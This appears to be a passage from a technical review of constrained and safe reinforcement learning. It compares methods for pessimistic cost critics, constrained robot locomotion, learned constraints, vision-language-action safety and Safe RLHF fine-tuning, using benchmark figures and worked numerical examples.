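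In *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) measured the bias in SAC-Lag's cost estimates. SAC-Lag adds a Lagrange multiplier to the off-policy algorithm soft actor-critic. On two tasks, they ran the current policy for 100 test episodes at various points in training and compared its average discounted cost with the critic's estimate. The estimates were far too low, and the policies often exceeded the cost limit.

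They argue that old data make the problem worse, because the critic has to predict the current policy's costs from steps that other policies took. But Gao and colleagues found consistent underestimation even in methods that learn from fresh runs, namely PID control and constrained policy optimization (CPO), which looks for the best small policy change that stays within the limit.

### An ensemble that steadies as it learns

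Wu and colleagues propose a method called Conservative Augmented Lagrangian, or CAL. It trains an ensemble of $E$ cost critics and replaces the single estimate with a deliberately high one:

$$\hat Q_C^{+}(s,a)=\text{mean}_i\,\hat Q_{C,i}(s,a)+k\cdot\text{sd}_i\,\hat Q_{C,i}(s,a).$$

If four critics predict costs of 20, 22, 24 and 26, the mean is 23 and the standard deviation is about 2.2. The pessimistic estimate is 24.1 with $k=0.5$ and 27.5 with $k=2$, so only the second exceeds a limit of 25. CAL uses this estimate to improve the policy and update the multiplier, but it computes each critic's training targets from that critic's own predictions, without the added pessimism.

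Pessimism makes the limit stricter than it needs to be. With $k=0.5$ and a standard deviation of 4, the mean estimate can be at most 23 to satisfy a limit of 25. To narrow this gap, CAL damps the policy's swings with the same kind of quadratic term that APPO uses. A steadier policy keeps visiting similar states, so the critics train on more data from those states and their estimates move closer together. If the standard deviation falls to 1, the mean estimate can rise to 24.5.

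Wu and colleagues observed this on PointButton2 and Hopper. The disagreement shrank towards zero, and the pessimistic estimate approached the true cost. The quadratic term also reduced violations and oscillation more than a much larger $k$ did without it.

Setting $k=0$ led to many more violations, and on PointButton2 and CarButton1 the final policy still exceeded the limit. This shows that pessimism helps, but it does not prove that underestimation caused the violations, because raising the cost estimates works like lowering the limit and would make the policy safer even if the critic were accurate. The comparisons with true cost are better evidence of underestimation.

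The main benchmarks used tasks from Safety Gym and a set of simulated running robots. The speed limit for the running robots was half the speed an unconstrained policy reached after a million steps. Over six runs per task, CAL earned about as much reward as the best methods that learn only from fresh data, and it used far fewer steps than their 5 million. None of those methods met the limit on every task. One of them, IPO, earned more reward than CAL on several Safety Gym tasks but clearly less on the running tasks.

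CAL also made more updates per step than its competitors, 20 on most tasks. On Hopper and PointButton2, giving the other off-policy methods more updates raised their reward but did not help them meet the limit. Wu and colleagues count CAL's small number of settings as an advantage, but one of them, the strength of the quadratic term, was 10 on most tasks, 100 on Ant and 1,000 on HalfCheetah and Humanoid.

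They also tested CAL on a real advertising platform, where a policy bids for ad slots on behalf of advertisers. The goal is to maximize the advertisers' total payments while meeting each advertiser's target return on investment. The trial covered 47,244 advertisers and 204.8 million bids over four weeks. The policy could change only once a week, so a bad one would stay in use for days. These are the results for the last two weeks, with payments on a normalized scale.

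| Method | Week 3 payments | Week 3 violations | Week 4 payments | Week 4 violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WCSAC | 0 | 22.6% | 25.6 | 22.7% |
| CVPO | 25.2 | 21.4% | 51.1 | 20.5% |
| CUP | 59.5 | 20.9% | 95.8 | 19.5% |
| Soft actor-critic with PID control | 29.7 | 23.1% | 58.2 | 23.1% |
| CAL | 208.7 | 18.2% | 226.4 | 17.3% |

CAL did best on both measures. Its week 4 payment score was more than twice CUP's, but this does not mean that advertisers paid twice as much, because one method scores 0 on the payment scale. The difference in violations is modest. A violation here means a disappointing return, and a rate of 17% would be unacceptable if it meant a collision.

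### Remembering dangerous states

Gao and colleagues designed MICE, short for Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation, to add cost near places where the robot has already been unsafe. A memory stores the unsafe states that the previous policy visited. For each new state $s$, the algorithm finds the ten most similar stored states and computes an extra cost,

$$c^I(s)=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{\xi}{\ell_i^2+\xi}},\qquad \xi=0.001,$$

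where $\ell_i$ is the distance to stored state $i$ in a compressed description of the states. An exact match adds 1 to the sum, while a stored state at distance 0.1 adds only 0.09. So the extra cost drops quickly with distance from the remembered danger.

The critic's target becomes $c+\beta c^I+\gamma Q_C(s',a')$, where the memory determines where to add cost and the weight $\beta$ controls how much. $\beta$ increases when the critic underestimates the costs of sampled runs and decreases when it overestimates them.

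The formula also multiplies $\beta$ by $\gamma^n$ at the $n$th update. With $\gamma=0.99$ and no measured error, 30 updates reduce $\beta$ to about 1% of its starting value. The proof that the critic converges to the true cost depends on this decay. It also assumes finitely many states, a separate table entry for each state-action pair, and infinitely many visits to every pair. The proof shows that the extra cost causes no lasting error in that setting, but it does not show that MICE corrects a neural network's bias.

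Gao and colleagues also bound the cost of the policy after one update:

$$J_C(\pi_{\text{new}})\le d-I+\frac{\sqrt{2\varphi}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\varphi$ limits the KL divergence between the old and new policies, and $\epsilon$ is the largest change in expected future cost from choosing one action with the new policy in any state. $I$ is the discounted total of the weighted extra cost under the new policy. With the paper's settings of $\varphi=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the last term is about $1{,}400\,\epsilon$, so even $\epsilon=0.1$ allows the cost to exceed $d-I$ by 140.

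CPO has the same bound without $I$. MICE's advantage in the bound is therefore close to zero for a policy that stays away from the remembered states. The proof also uses exact values for future costs, so it leaves out the critic error that MICE is meant to correct.

The experimental evidence is stronger. Gao and colleagues ran MICE on four navigation tasks and four running tasks, with a cost limit of 25, 10 million steps and six runs per method. MICE reduced violations on the navigation tasks and stayed within the limit throughout training on the running tasks, usually with similar or better return than the other methods. Checks over 1,000 episodes showed that the critic's bias approached zero.

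Another experiment by Gao and colleagues addresses the objection that any increase in estimated cost would have made the policy safer. Replacing the memory-based cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15 lowered the return. Violations were more frequent with a constant of 5 than with 3, so where the extra cost applies matters as well as its size.

MICE can only store dangers that the robot has already encountered. For tasks such as driving, where collecting unsafe examples is very expensive, Gao and colleagues suggest filling the memory from existing recordings.

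### Pessimism without new data

In offline learning, the developer has only recordings and cannot try out a half-trained policy. When new runs are possible, the robot tries actions whose cost the critic underestimates, and the results tend to correct the estimate. Offline, the error remains, and the policy can move towards actions that the recordings do not contain.

*Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng et al., 2025) makes the cost critic pessimistic in two ways. It subtracts $\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q_C(s,a)]$ from the critic's training loss, which pushes up the estimated cost of actions the current policy favours. It also uses the mean plus $k$ standard deviations of an ensemble's cost estimates, as CAL does, to decide whether the next update should raise reward, lower cost or do some of both.

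Their method, DRCORL, also keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour, which it learns to imitate with a diffusion model (the kind of network behind many image generators). They prove that if the policy is close enough to this behaviour, its cost cannot be much higher, but the bound is very loose. If the cost per step is at most 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, the total discounted cost cannot exceed 100, yet a KL divergence of 0.01 adds more than 1,400 to the bound.

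Imitating the recordings was not safe in the tests anyway. The next table gives reward and cost for four running tasks. A reward of 0 matches the worst recorded episode and 1 matches the best. A cost above 1 exceeds the limit. CPQ is an earlier method that assigns high costs to actions outside the data.

| Task | Imitation: reward, cost | CPQ: reward, cost | DRCORL: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
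| Ant | 0.99, 4.36 | −1.01, 0.00 | 0.88, 0.89 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.98, 19.04 | 0.71, 14.70 | 0.86, 0.00 |
| Hopper | 0.76, 12.14 | 0.57, 0.00 | 0.68, 0.79 |
| Walker2d | 0.78, 5.38 | 0.08, 0.96 | 0.74, 0.30 |

CPQ was too pessimistic on Ant, where its reward fell below that of the worst recording, and not pessimistic enough on HalfCheetah, where its cost was almost 15 times the limit. DRCORL stayed within the limit on all four tasks and kept most of the reward. But it combines pessimistic critics with the penalty for leaving the data and a rule for handling conflicts between reward and cost, so these results do not show how much the critics contributed.

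Tao, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation*, apply pessimism to particular actions. They label a recorded action unsafe if a high cost follows within a set number of steps, and train a classifier on these labels. A generative model then produces new state-action pairs. The method keeps the pairs that the classifier marks as unsafe, as well as those that the generative model reconstructs poorly, because poor reconstruction suggests that a pair lies outside the data.

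Training pushes the average estimated cost of these examples above one threshold and their average estimated reward below a second. The lower reward makes the policy less likely to choose a dangerous action whose cost the critic still underestimates. Tao and colleagues prove that a strong enough penalty raises the cost estimates above the threshold. The required strength depends on how common each combination is in the recordings compared with the generated examples, so it can be very large for dangers that the generative model rarely produces.

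### Taking the highest of four estimates

*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) uses pessimistic critics after training. Its robots adapt to a new task by taking the history of earlier episodes as input, while the network's parameters stay fixed. At each step the policy proposes several actions (eight in the tasks with continuous movement), and four critics predict the future cost of each. A filter compares the highest of the four predictions for each action with the remaining cost budget.

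An action whose predicted cost exceeds the budget by $x$ has its weight multiplied by $e^{-x}$. An excess of 2 leaves about 14% of the weight, so the robot can still choose the action. The filter actually compares costs with 1.25 or 1.5 times the remaining budget, depending on the task. This extra allowance, which the main theorem does not include, offsets some of the pessimism.

Kwon and colleagues tested whether taking the maximum of the four critics' predictions, instead of the mean, makes the predictions more consistent. Each prediction should be at least as high as the next step's cost plus the discounted prediction for what follows. The researchers measured the average shortfall with both methods.

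| Task | Shortfall with the mean | Shortfall with the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom | 169.0 | 67.2 |
| Point | 0.053 | 0.248 |
| Car | 11.0 | 0.104 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.257 | 0.386 |
| Ant | 1.089 | 0.719 |

The maximum reduced the shortfall on three tasks and increased it on two. It can increase the shortfall because it also raises the predictions for the next step. The test measures whether the critics' predictions agree with one another from step to step, so a critic could pass it and still be wrong about the true cost.

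On Ant, the filter raised the average return from 248 to 324 and cut the average cost from 1.34 to 0.34. On HalfCheetah, it cut the cost by 81%, from 1.84 to 0.35, but the return also fell by 39%. On Point and Car, the filtered policy had a higher cost than the unfiltered one in the earliest episodes, when it had little history to use.

Kwon and colleagues suggest that the filter was too cautious on HalfCheetah because their model of the robot's motion was least accurate there. The filter does not use the motion predictions to choose actions, so this could only be an indirect cause. The motion model and the critics share part of their network, so a poor representation might have affected both.

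### When the critics agree and are wrong

An ensemble helps only to the extent that its members make different errors. In CAL, all the critics learn from the same data and differ only in their random starting weights. If the data contain no collisions in a corridor, every critic may predict a low cost there, in which case the standard deviation will be small.

In the earlier example with ten actions, each action has a true cost of 10 and each critic's error has a standard deviation of 2, but now there are four critics. The table shows how the average value of the lowest estimate depends on how much of the error the critics share.

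| Errors of the four critics | Mean only | Mean plus 0.5 sd | Mean plus 2 sd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 8.5 | 9.2 | 10.7 |
| Half of the variance shared | 7.6 | 8.1 | 9.5 |
| Identical | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

A modest amount of pessimism removes most of the bias if the critics' errors are independent, but if the errors are identical, the ensemble is no better than a single critic for any value of $k$. Gao and colleagues found a result between these two cases when they trained two critics separately and used the higher prediction. Underestimation decreased but did not disappear, and they attribute the remainder to correlation between the networks.

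Shared errors are a particular problem for CAL because it relaxes the limit as the critics come to agree, even if they agree on an estimate that is too low. On Hopper and PointButton2, the estimates approached the true cost as the disagreement shrank. But early in training on PointButton2, the pessimistic estimate was not above the true cost. Wu and colleagues say this is because costs are rare in this task and therefore hard to learn.

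Even when the critics disagree, their standard deviation is not a calibrated measure of uncertainty. Wu and colleagues describe the pessimistic estimate as an approximate upper bound with high confidence and support this with a test at $k=2$, but most of their benchmark runs used $k=0.5$. If the uncertainty were normally distributed and the critics' spread described it perfectly, the estimate would exceed the true cost about 98% of the time at $k=2$ but only about 69% at $k=0.5$.

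Taking the maximum has a similar problem. If the true cost behaved like one more draw from the same distribution as the four predictions, the highest prediction would exceed it 80% of the time. Adding more critics raises that figure, so ensemble size also sets the degree of pessimism. Kwon and colleagues list critic calibration among their method's limitations and name improving it as a goal for future work.

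### Too much pessimism

In CAL's experiments, a high $k$ lowered cost but could also limit reward. If the critics' estimates for an action differ widely, its pessimistic cost is high, so a robot that is still learning avoids the action and collects no data that could bring the estimates closer together. An overestimate can therefore last much longer than an underestimate, which the robot's own experience tends to correct.

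Wu and colleagues rely on the quadratic term to counter this, since agreement near the current policy lets the policy expand outward. They found that making the term too strong slows the expansion and reduces reward. Gao and colleagues argue that overestimation is useful near known dangers, where exploration would cause violations, and that it spreads little because the policy avoids those actions. The adjustable weight in MICE is meant to remove any excess. Kwon and colleagues suggest adapting the strength of their filter to the local uncertainty and the remaining budget.

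Running the policy and counting the costs can reveal errors that all the critics share. Guo and colleagues propose extending their offline method to allow a small number of such runs. Rare accidents make this check less precise. For the robot that gets wedged against a hazard in one run out of ten, the average over 100 runs has a standard error of 6, more than the gap between its true average cost of 20 and the limit of 25. With 1,000 runs the standard error falls to 1.9, but a real robot would get wedged about 100 times during those runs.

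## Trials on robots and with constraints learned from demonstrations

In most robot trials, researchers define the cost by hand, as a count of how often a joint turns too fast, a motor exceeds its torque limit or the body hits something. Only the critic that predicts the total is learned. These trials can therefore show whether training oscillates and whether the critic is accurate, but they reveal little about how policies exploit a cost model. Evidence of exploitation has to come from the few studies that also learn the cost, from expert demonstrations or from a vision model's judgements of camera images.

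### A floor under walking speed

Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019), in *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, turned the usual problem round. Their robots minimize a cost, such as motor power, while keeping a reward, such as walking speed, above a floor. The multiplier therefore weights the reward, and the policy maximizes

$$\lambda\,(Q_r-\bar V)-Q_c,$$

where $Q_r$ and $Q_c$ are the critics' predictions of future reward and cost and $\bar V$ is the floor.

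An untrained robot cannot walk, so it violates the floor from the start, and the multiplier grows until the robot learns. By then, both the multiplier and the values from which the policy learns can be very large. Bohez and colleagues note that large swings in these values make training unstable. They divide the objective by $1+\lambda$, as Stooke and colleagues do, and cap the multiplier so that the weight on cost never falls below a small minimum. The multiplier starts at this cap. These measures limit the size of the learning signal but do not remove the multiplier's lag.

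The lag appeared when they trained a simulated four-legged robot, the Minitaur, to walk at 0.5 m/s or more over rough ground. With a single multiplier, the robot swung between walking too slowly and too fast, using too much power when it went too fast, though it eventually settled. Giving each state its own multiplier, computed by a neural network, kept the speed closer to the 0.5 m/s minimum and used slightly less power.

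This seems to conflict with the argument behind ALaM that such networks make oscillation worse. But the single multiplier enforced a minimum average speed, while the network enforced a minimum speed in every state, so the two differed in their constraints as well. Steady walking may also need about the same multiplier in most states, and then the network does little harm by spreading changes from one state to its neighbours.

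With the network, the robot's speed ended 0.01 to 0.05 m/s above minimum speeds of 0.1 to 0.5 m/s. At the 0.5 m/s minimum, its average penalty, mostly motor power, was 143 watts. With the best fixed weight, the robot exceeded that minimum by 0.13 m/s and had a penalty of 251 watts.

Two other simulated tasks show when hugging occurs. A humanoid had to earn a reward of at least 0.9 out of 1 while using as little force as possible. When it had to walk, it earned 0.903 in the second half of each episode, although it could earn 0.984 without the penalty on force. When it had to stand, it earned 0.998, because standing takes little effort and there was nothing to gain from a lower reward.

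Bohez and colleagues also trained a real Sawyer robot arm to move a cube to a target while keeping the cube in a camera's view at least 95% of the time. Predicted visibility reached the 95% minimum after about 200 training steps and then stayed nearly constant while the arm learned to reach the target, with no sign of the Minitaur's swings. However, the learning curves show the critic's predictions, so they could miss violations if the critic overestimated visibility.

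### Limits on legged robots

Lee, Schroth and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Legged Locomotion*, set the cost limit to zero. Their simulated ANYmal C robot incurred a cost whenever a joint turned faster than 6 rad/s. Since the cost can't be negative, it is never below the limit, so the multiplier never falls. This rules out the usual oscillation but makes the starting value critical. The table shows their five attempts with the basic update. Each starting multiplier is $\log(1+e^x)$, where $x$ is the published setting. This function keeps the multiplier positive.

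| Starting multiplier | Step size | Reward | Violations per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 0.001 | 1.69 | 0.02 |
| 0.47 | 0 | 1.81 | 0.06 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 25.05 | 4.42 |
| 0.22 | 0.001 | 23.70 | 1.08 |
| 0.24 | 0.001 | 23.68 | 0.99 |

Without any constraint, the robot earned a reward of 24.96 and broke the speed limit 533 times per episode. A fixed multiplier of 0.20 removed over 99% of those violations, but with a multiplier of 0.47 the robot hardly did its task. *CaT* (2024) reports a similar failure in another simulated legged robot, which learned nothing when training enforced its constraints too strictly. Lee and colleagues chose a version of P3O, the fixed-penalty method, that puts reward and cost on a common scale. With the first setting they tried, the robot earned 24.13 with 0.49 violations per episode.

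They also found a source of critic error unrelated to choosing the lowest estimate. Once violations became rare, the cost critic often predicted negative future costs, which are impossible here. An output layer that allows only positive predictions cut violations from 0.28 to 0.05 per episode on a task with torque limits, while reward fell only from 73.12 to 72.83. They give no spread across runs for this comparison, but the fix takes little compute and doesn't need an ensemble.

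Lee and colleagues ran their physical trial on a four-legged robot with wheels on its feet. In training, they limited joint speed to 6 rad/s and torque to 75 Nm, while the hardware could manage about 8 rad/s and 100 Nm. They chose tight limits to make the test demanding, but the 25% gap also served as a safety margin. When the robot crossed a 20 cm block, its joint speed briefly exceeded the training limit twice, while torque stayed within its limit. The robot slowed down before stepping off the block. A policy trained with ordinary penalties in the reward sped up instead and violated the limits more. The results are plotted over time without violation rates, so we can't say how much of the margin the robot typically used.

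Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, give numbers for the hardware. They trained walking robots under 11 constraints with a logarithmic barrier, which for a single constraint means maximizing

$$J_R(\pi)+\frac{1}{t}\log\big(d-J_C(\pi)\big).$$

Differentiating shows that the barrier charges a price of $1/\big(t(d-J_C)\big)$ per unit of cost. The price rises steeply near the limit but is never zero, so the policy has a reason to stay inside. The price times the unused allowance is $1/t$, not zero as in complementary slackness, so some allowance always remains. The price depends only on the current cost, so it also has no accumulated violations to work off. (When a policy starts outside a limit, the algorithm temporarily loosens that limit.)

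They compared the barrier with P3O in simulation on Raibo, a four-legged robot. These are the final costs for the five constraints where P3O came closest to the limit.

| Constraint | Limit | P3O | Barrier, $t=10$ | Barrier, $t=100$ | Barrier, $t=1000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint angles out of range | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.004 | 0.015 | 0.023 |
| Departure from set gait | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
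| Unwanted body motion | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Foot slip (m/s) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| Left–right asymmetry | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

P3O's penalty is zero within the limit, and its policy ended at or just below all five limits. The policy trained with the barrier at $t=100$ stayed clearly below them and earned slightly more reward (−0.242 against −0.271), so P3O's policy cannot have been the best one within the limits. With $t=10$ the robot followed its speed commands poorly, and with $t=1000$ it exceeded the limit on body motion.

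Kim and colleagues then recorded about 25 minutes of sensor data from the real Raibo outdoors. Joint angle, speed and torque had costs of 0.007, 0.001 and 0.002, all well below the limit of 0.025. An angle cost of 0.007 means joints were outside their allowed range in 0.7% of readings. The result is encouraging because the real robot ran a second network, which had learned to imitate the constrained policy using only on-board sensors. But only three of the 11 constraints could be checked from the sensor data, and the hardware figures cover only the barrier method, so they don't show whether P3O's policy, which was barely within its limits in simulation, would have broken them outdoors.

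### A wheeled robot among pedestrians

Neither legged robot in these physical trials used an adjustable multiplier. Lee, Heo and colleagues tested one in *Dual Variable Actor-Critic for Adaptive Safe Reinforcement Learning*, on a wheeled Jackal robot that drives to a series of goals while avoiding walls, obstacles and pedestrians. They trained every policy in simulation and ran only the final version of each on the robot, without further training, so any oscillation happened in the simulator.

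Their own method, DVAC, avoids the feedback between policy and multiplier. The policy takes the multiplier as an input and trains on many randomly chosen values. After training, a search finds the value at which the cost critic's prediction equals the limit. If the critic underestimated the cost, the search would choose too low a multiplier, so they use a pessimistic training loss much like the one in DRCORL.

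| Method | Cost, sparse simulation | Cost, crowded simulation | Cost, real robot | Reward, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic with PID control | 19.8 | 83.8 | 27.6 | 26.1 |
| CPO | 18.4 | 81.4 | 27.5 | 22.8 |
| OffTRC | 12.0 | 69.8 | 17.6 | 27.4 |
| DVAC | 16.1 | 68.4 | 3.7 | 25.0 |

DVAC had by far the lowest cost on the real robot and gave up little reward. But the paper does not state the Jackal's cost limit, so we can't tell which policies met it. In simulation, average cost also depended heavily on the surroundings. The sparse setting had two obstacles and no pedestrians. Adding four pedestrians, one more than in any training episode, raised every method's cost at least fourfold. DVAC's search is meant to adapt to such changes, but its cost in the crowd was barely lower than OffTRC's.

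### Learning the constraint from experts

Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, assume that the reward is known and that experts were maximizing it under an unknown constraint. Their method learns a cost function $c$ by repeating two steps. The first trains a new policy to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its cost under a threshold $\beta$. The second refits the cost function by solving

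$$\max_c\ J_{\text{mix}}(c)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_E(c)\le\beta,$$

where $J_{\text{mix}}(c)$ is the average cost of a mixture of all the policies trained so far and $J_E(c)$ is the average cost of the expert demonstrations. The cost therefore rises for behaviour that the policies show and the experts do not.

If a delivery robot takes a shortcut across a flower bed that no expert crosses, the second step raises the cost of the flower bed, and the next policy has to find another route. If experts avoid that route too, its cost also rises. Each policy that exploits a gap in the learned cost provides the data to close it, but the gap closes only if the refitting continues.

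The mixture gives more weight to policies that behave least like the experts. When Gaurav and colleagues refitted the cost against only the latest policy, training on one small grid tended to diverge or cycle. This makes sense because once the robot stops entering the flower bed, nothing in the latest data keeps the cost of entering it high.

They also compared two ways of solving the second step on a 7-by-7 grid. When they used a Lagrange multiplier, it oscillated, and the share of demonstrations that satisfied the learned constraint started high and then fell. With a fixed penalty on the excess $J_E(c)-\beta$, the share did not fall in this way. They present both results as graphs without numerical values, and the graph of the multiplier shows a single run. The Lagrangian version still recovered a noisy but reasonable constraint.

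The oscillation here is between the multiplier and the cost function, while the policies stay fixed. If the mixture visits some square $m$ times on average and the experts visit it $e$ times, that square's cost contributes $(m-\lambda e)\,c$ to the Lagrangian. Costs lie between 0 and 1, so the best cost for the square is 1 when $\lambda<m/e$ and 0 when $\lambda>m/e$. This is the same abrupt switch as in the two-response chatbot without a KL penalty. (A neural network changes its outputs more gradually, so it would swing rather than jump.)

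With the fixed penalty, the mean squared error between the learned and true costs was 0.02 to 0.08 on two grids and two pole-balancing tasks, compared with 0.11 to 0.31 for two earlier methods. A more accurate constraint did not always lead to a better policy. On the simulated HalfCheetah, the new method's error was 0.05 and that of ICRL, an earlier method, was 0.35, but ICRL's policy behaved more like the experts on average. Both policies varied a lot between runs.

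Gaurav and colleagues also learned a constraint from about 100 recordings of cars on real highways. At 20 m/s, it required a distance of 60 to 80 metres from the car in front, or about three to four seconds of travel. This distance is plausible, but nobody knows the true constraint, and they did not test the learned one on a vehicle.

Different constraints can also explain the same demonstrations. Gaurav and colleagues' convergence proof uses a cost proportional to the reward, scaled so that the experts just meet the threshold. This cost rules out every policy that earns more reward than the experts, whether or not it is dangerous. A learned cost can therefore reproduce expert behaviour without measuring harm, and it might fail where that behaviour is no longer safe.

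### Robots that follow written instructions

In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used constrained reinforcement learning to fine-tune a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), the approach starts from written definitions of unsafe events, deliberately provokes unsafe behaviour, and then trains the policy with a separate budget for each cost. The costs are therefore still hand-written. Papernotes' summary of *SafeVLA* reports an 83.58% reduction in the cost of violations and a 3.85% gain in task performance.

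In *ShieldVLA*, Tayal and Nambi (2026) reran SafeVLA in five simulated environments and compared it with their own method. The table gives the average cost per episode, with the success rate in brackets. An episode counts as a success only if the robot reaches its goal without any violations.

| Task | No constraint | SafeVLA | ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple car | 45.7 (8%) | 2.66 (22%) | 1.30 (32%) |
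| TurtleBot navigation | 22.2 (30%) | 14.6 (34%) | 6.90 (54%) |
| Household navigation | 13.2 (45%) | 1.82 (59%) | 1.44 (68%) |
| Household fetching | 14.1 (15%) | 8.98 (34%) | 5.50 (49%) |
| Arm reaching past an obstacle | 45.0 (10%) | 13.4 (34%) | 3.50 (45%) |

SafeVLA cut the cost by 94% on the simple car but by only about a third on TurtleBot navigation and household fetching. ShieldVLA did better on every task, but even on its best task it failed or broke a safety rule in about a third of episodes. Tayal and Nambi report that it reduced cost by an average of 57% relative to SafeVLA. Summing the costs in the table across tasks gives a reduction of 55%, and weighting each task equally gives 47%.

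ShieldVLA learns its cost from a general vision-language model, which scores each camera frame on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is and how much room there is to manoeuvre. A simple statistical fit converts the weighted total of these scores into a safety margin, using one label per episode that records whether anything unsafe happened. A critic then uses these margins to predict the worst future margin, instead of the total cost that an ordinary cost critic predicts. Training uses only the reward in states that the critic classifies as safe, and otherwise only pushes the policy towards safer actions. A multiplier sets the strength of that push, so it has no effect in states classified as safe.

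On the simple car, where the true distance to obstacles is available, training with the true distance gave a cost of 1.13, compared with 1.30 when training with the learned margin. The difference is well within the variation between runs, so there is little sign that the policy exploited the learned margin on this task.

The results on the other tasks are harder to interpret. Replacing the learned margin with a plain collision flag lowered the cost from 6.90 to 2.80 on TurtleBot navigation and from 3.50 to 1.20 on arm reaching, but success rates also fell, to 31% and 25%. The learned margin may have missed some dangers, or the flag may just have made the robots too cautious. On the two household tasks, the learned margin gave the lower cost.

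Tayal and Nambi attribute ShieldVLA's advantage to its switch between reward and safety. On TurtleBot navigation, however, the same critic with an ordinary Lagrangian penalty already lowered the cost from SafeVLA's 14.6 to 7.80. The switch lowered it only slightly further, to 6.90, but raised success from 33% to 54%.

They also name two limitations: smaller vision-language models score rare dangerous frames inaccurately, and the critic needs enough experience near the boundary, which is hard to collect when unsafe events are very rare. *SafeDojo* (2026) takes its costs from a model that predicts future video, so a policy could exploit errors in both the predicted events and their costs. *VLSA* (2025) objects that training like SafeVLA's puts no explicit limit on the robot's actions during deployment.

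Tayal and Nambi leave tests on physical robots to future work. The trials on the Sawyer arm, the legged robots and the Jackal all used hand-written costs, so they cannot show whether a policy would exploit a learned cost on real hardware.

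## Fine-tuning language models under a learned harm limit

Fine-tuning a chatbot under a harm limit can involve both a changing multiplier and a learned measure of harm. Dai and colleagues believed Safe RLHF was the first method to combine constrained reinforcement learning with training on human feedback. Several later methods reuse its data, code or cost models.

### Labels, limit and multiplier in Safe RLHF

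Annotators label a reply safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy violation and financial crime. They then compare replies to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed with one another on 69.00% of helpfulness judgements and 66.53% of safety judgements, compared with 61.65% when they gave a single overall preference.

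The labels give the cost model its zero point. Let $s=+1$ for a harmful reply and $s=-1$ for a harmless one. For a pair in which annotators judged the first reply more harmful, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma(c_1-c_2)-\log\sigma(s_1c_1)-\log\sigma(s_2c_2),$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the two cost scores. Suppose the first reply is harmful, the second is harmless, and the model scores them 3 and 1. The three terms are 0.13, 0.05 and 1.31, and the last is large because a harmless reply has a positive score. Lowering both scores by 2 leaves the first term unchanged but cuts the total from 1.49 to 0.75. The comparisons matter too. When Dai and colleagues used the output of a plain safety classifier as the cost, training improved harmlessness much less.

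Dai and colleagues' limit on the average cost includes an offset:

$$\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)]+h\le 0.$$

The offset $h$ controls how likely harmful replies are, and the cost limit is $-h$. The original notation for the offset is $d$, which this report uses for the limit. The label terms treat $\sigma(c)$ as the probability that a reply is harmful, so a score of 0 means a 50% chance and a score of −3 means about 5%. A limit of −3 therefore requires replies to be much safer on average than a limit of 0 does.

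The multiplier update works on the logarithm of $\lambda$:

$$\ln\lambda\leftarrow\ln\lambda+\alpha\,\lambda\,(\hat J_C-d),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\hat J_C$ is a moving average of the cost model's scores. The logarithm keeps $\lambda$ positive without any clipping. It also makes the speed of the update depend on $\lambda$, because each update changes $\lambda$ by roughly $\alpha\lambda^2$ times the excess cost. With $\alpha=0.04$ and a steady excess of 5, the multiplier takes about 46 updates to climb from 0.1 to 1, and only six more to pass 10. So after a long safe stretch has brought the multiplier near zero, it responds slowly when harmful replies return.

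Like Stooke and colleagues, Dai and colleagues divide the objective by $1+\lambda$, but they keep the KL penalty at a constant $\beta/2$. Relative to the undivided objective $r-\lambda c$, the penalty's strength is $\beta(1+\lambda)/2$. With their $\beta$ of 0.1, that is 0.1 at $\lambda=1$ and 0.5 at $\lambda=9$. A stronger penalty adds damping, so this should help steady training when $\lambda$ is high.

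### Three rounds on Alpaca-7B

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, an open model that gives both harmful and harmless replies. They ran the process three times, producing Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3. Each round had its own cost model. The accuracies below come from test data.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost limit | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Starting multiplier | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
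| Multiplier step size | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | 74.47% | 76.07% | 74.17% |
| Replies classified correctly | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% |

On a set of evaluation prompts, annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's replies harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. In human comparisons, Beaver-v3's Elo rating (a score computed from wins and losses) was 364 points higher than Alpaca-7B's for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. Those gaps correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of direct comparisons.

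This is good evidence that the whole process made the model safer, because people judged the replies. It does not show how much the constraint contributed, since the prompts, labels, cost model, limit and step size also changed between rounds. The evaluation set included a tenth of the prompts from each round of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), so it resembled the training prompts.

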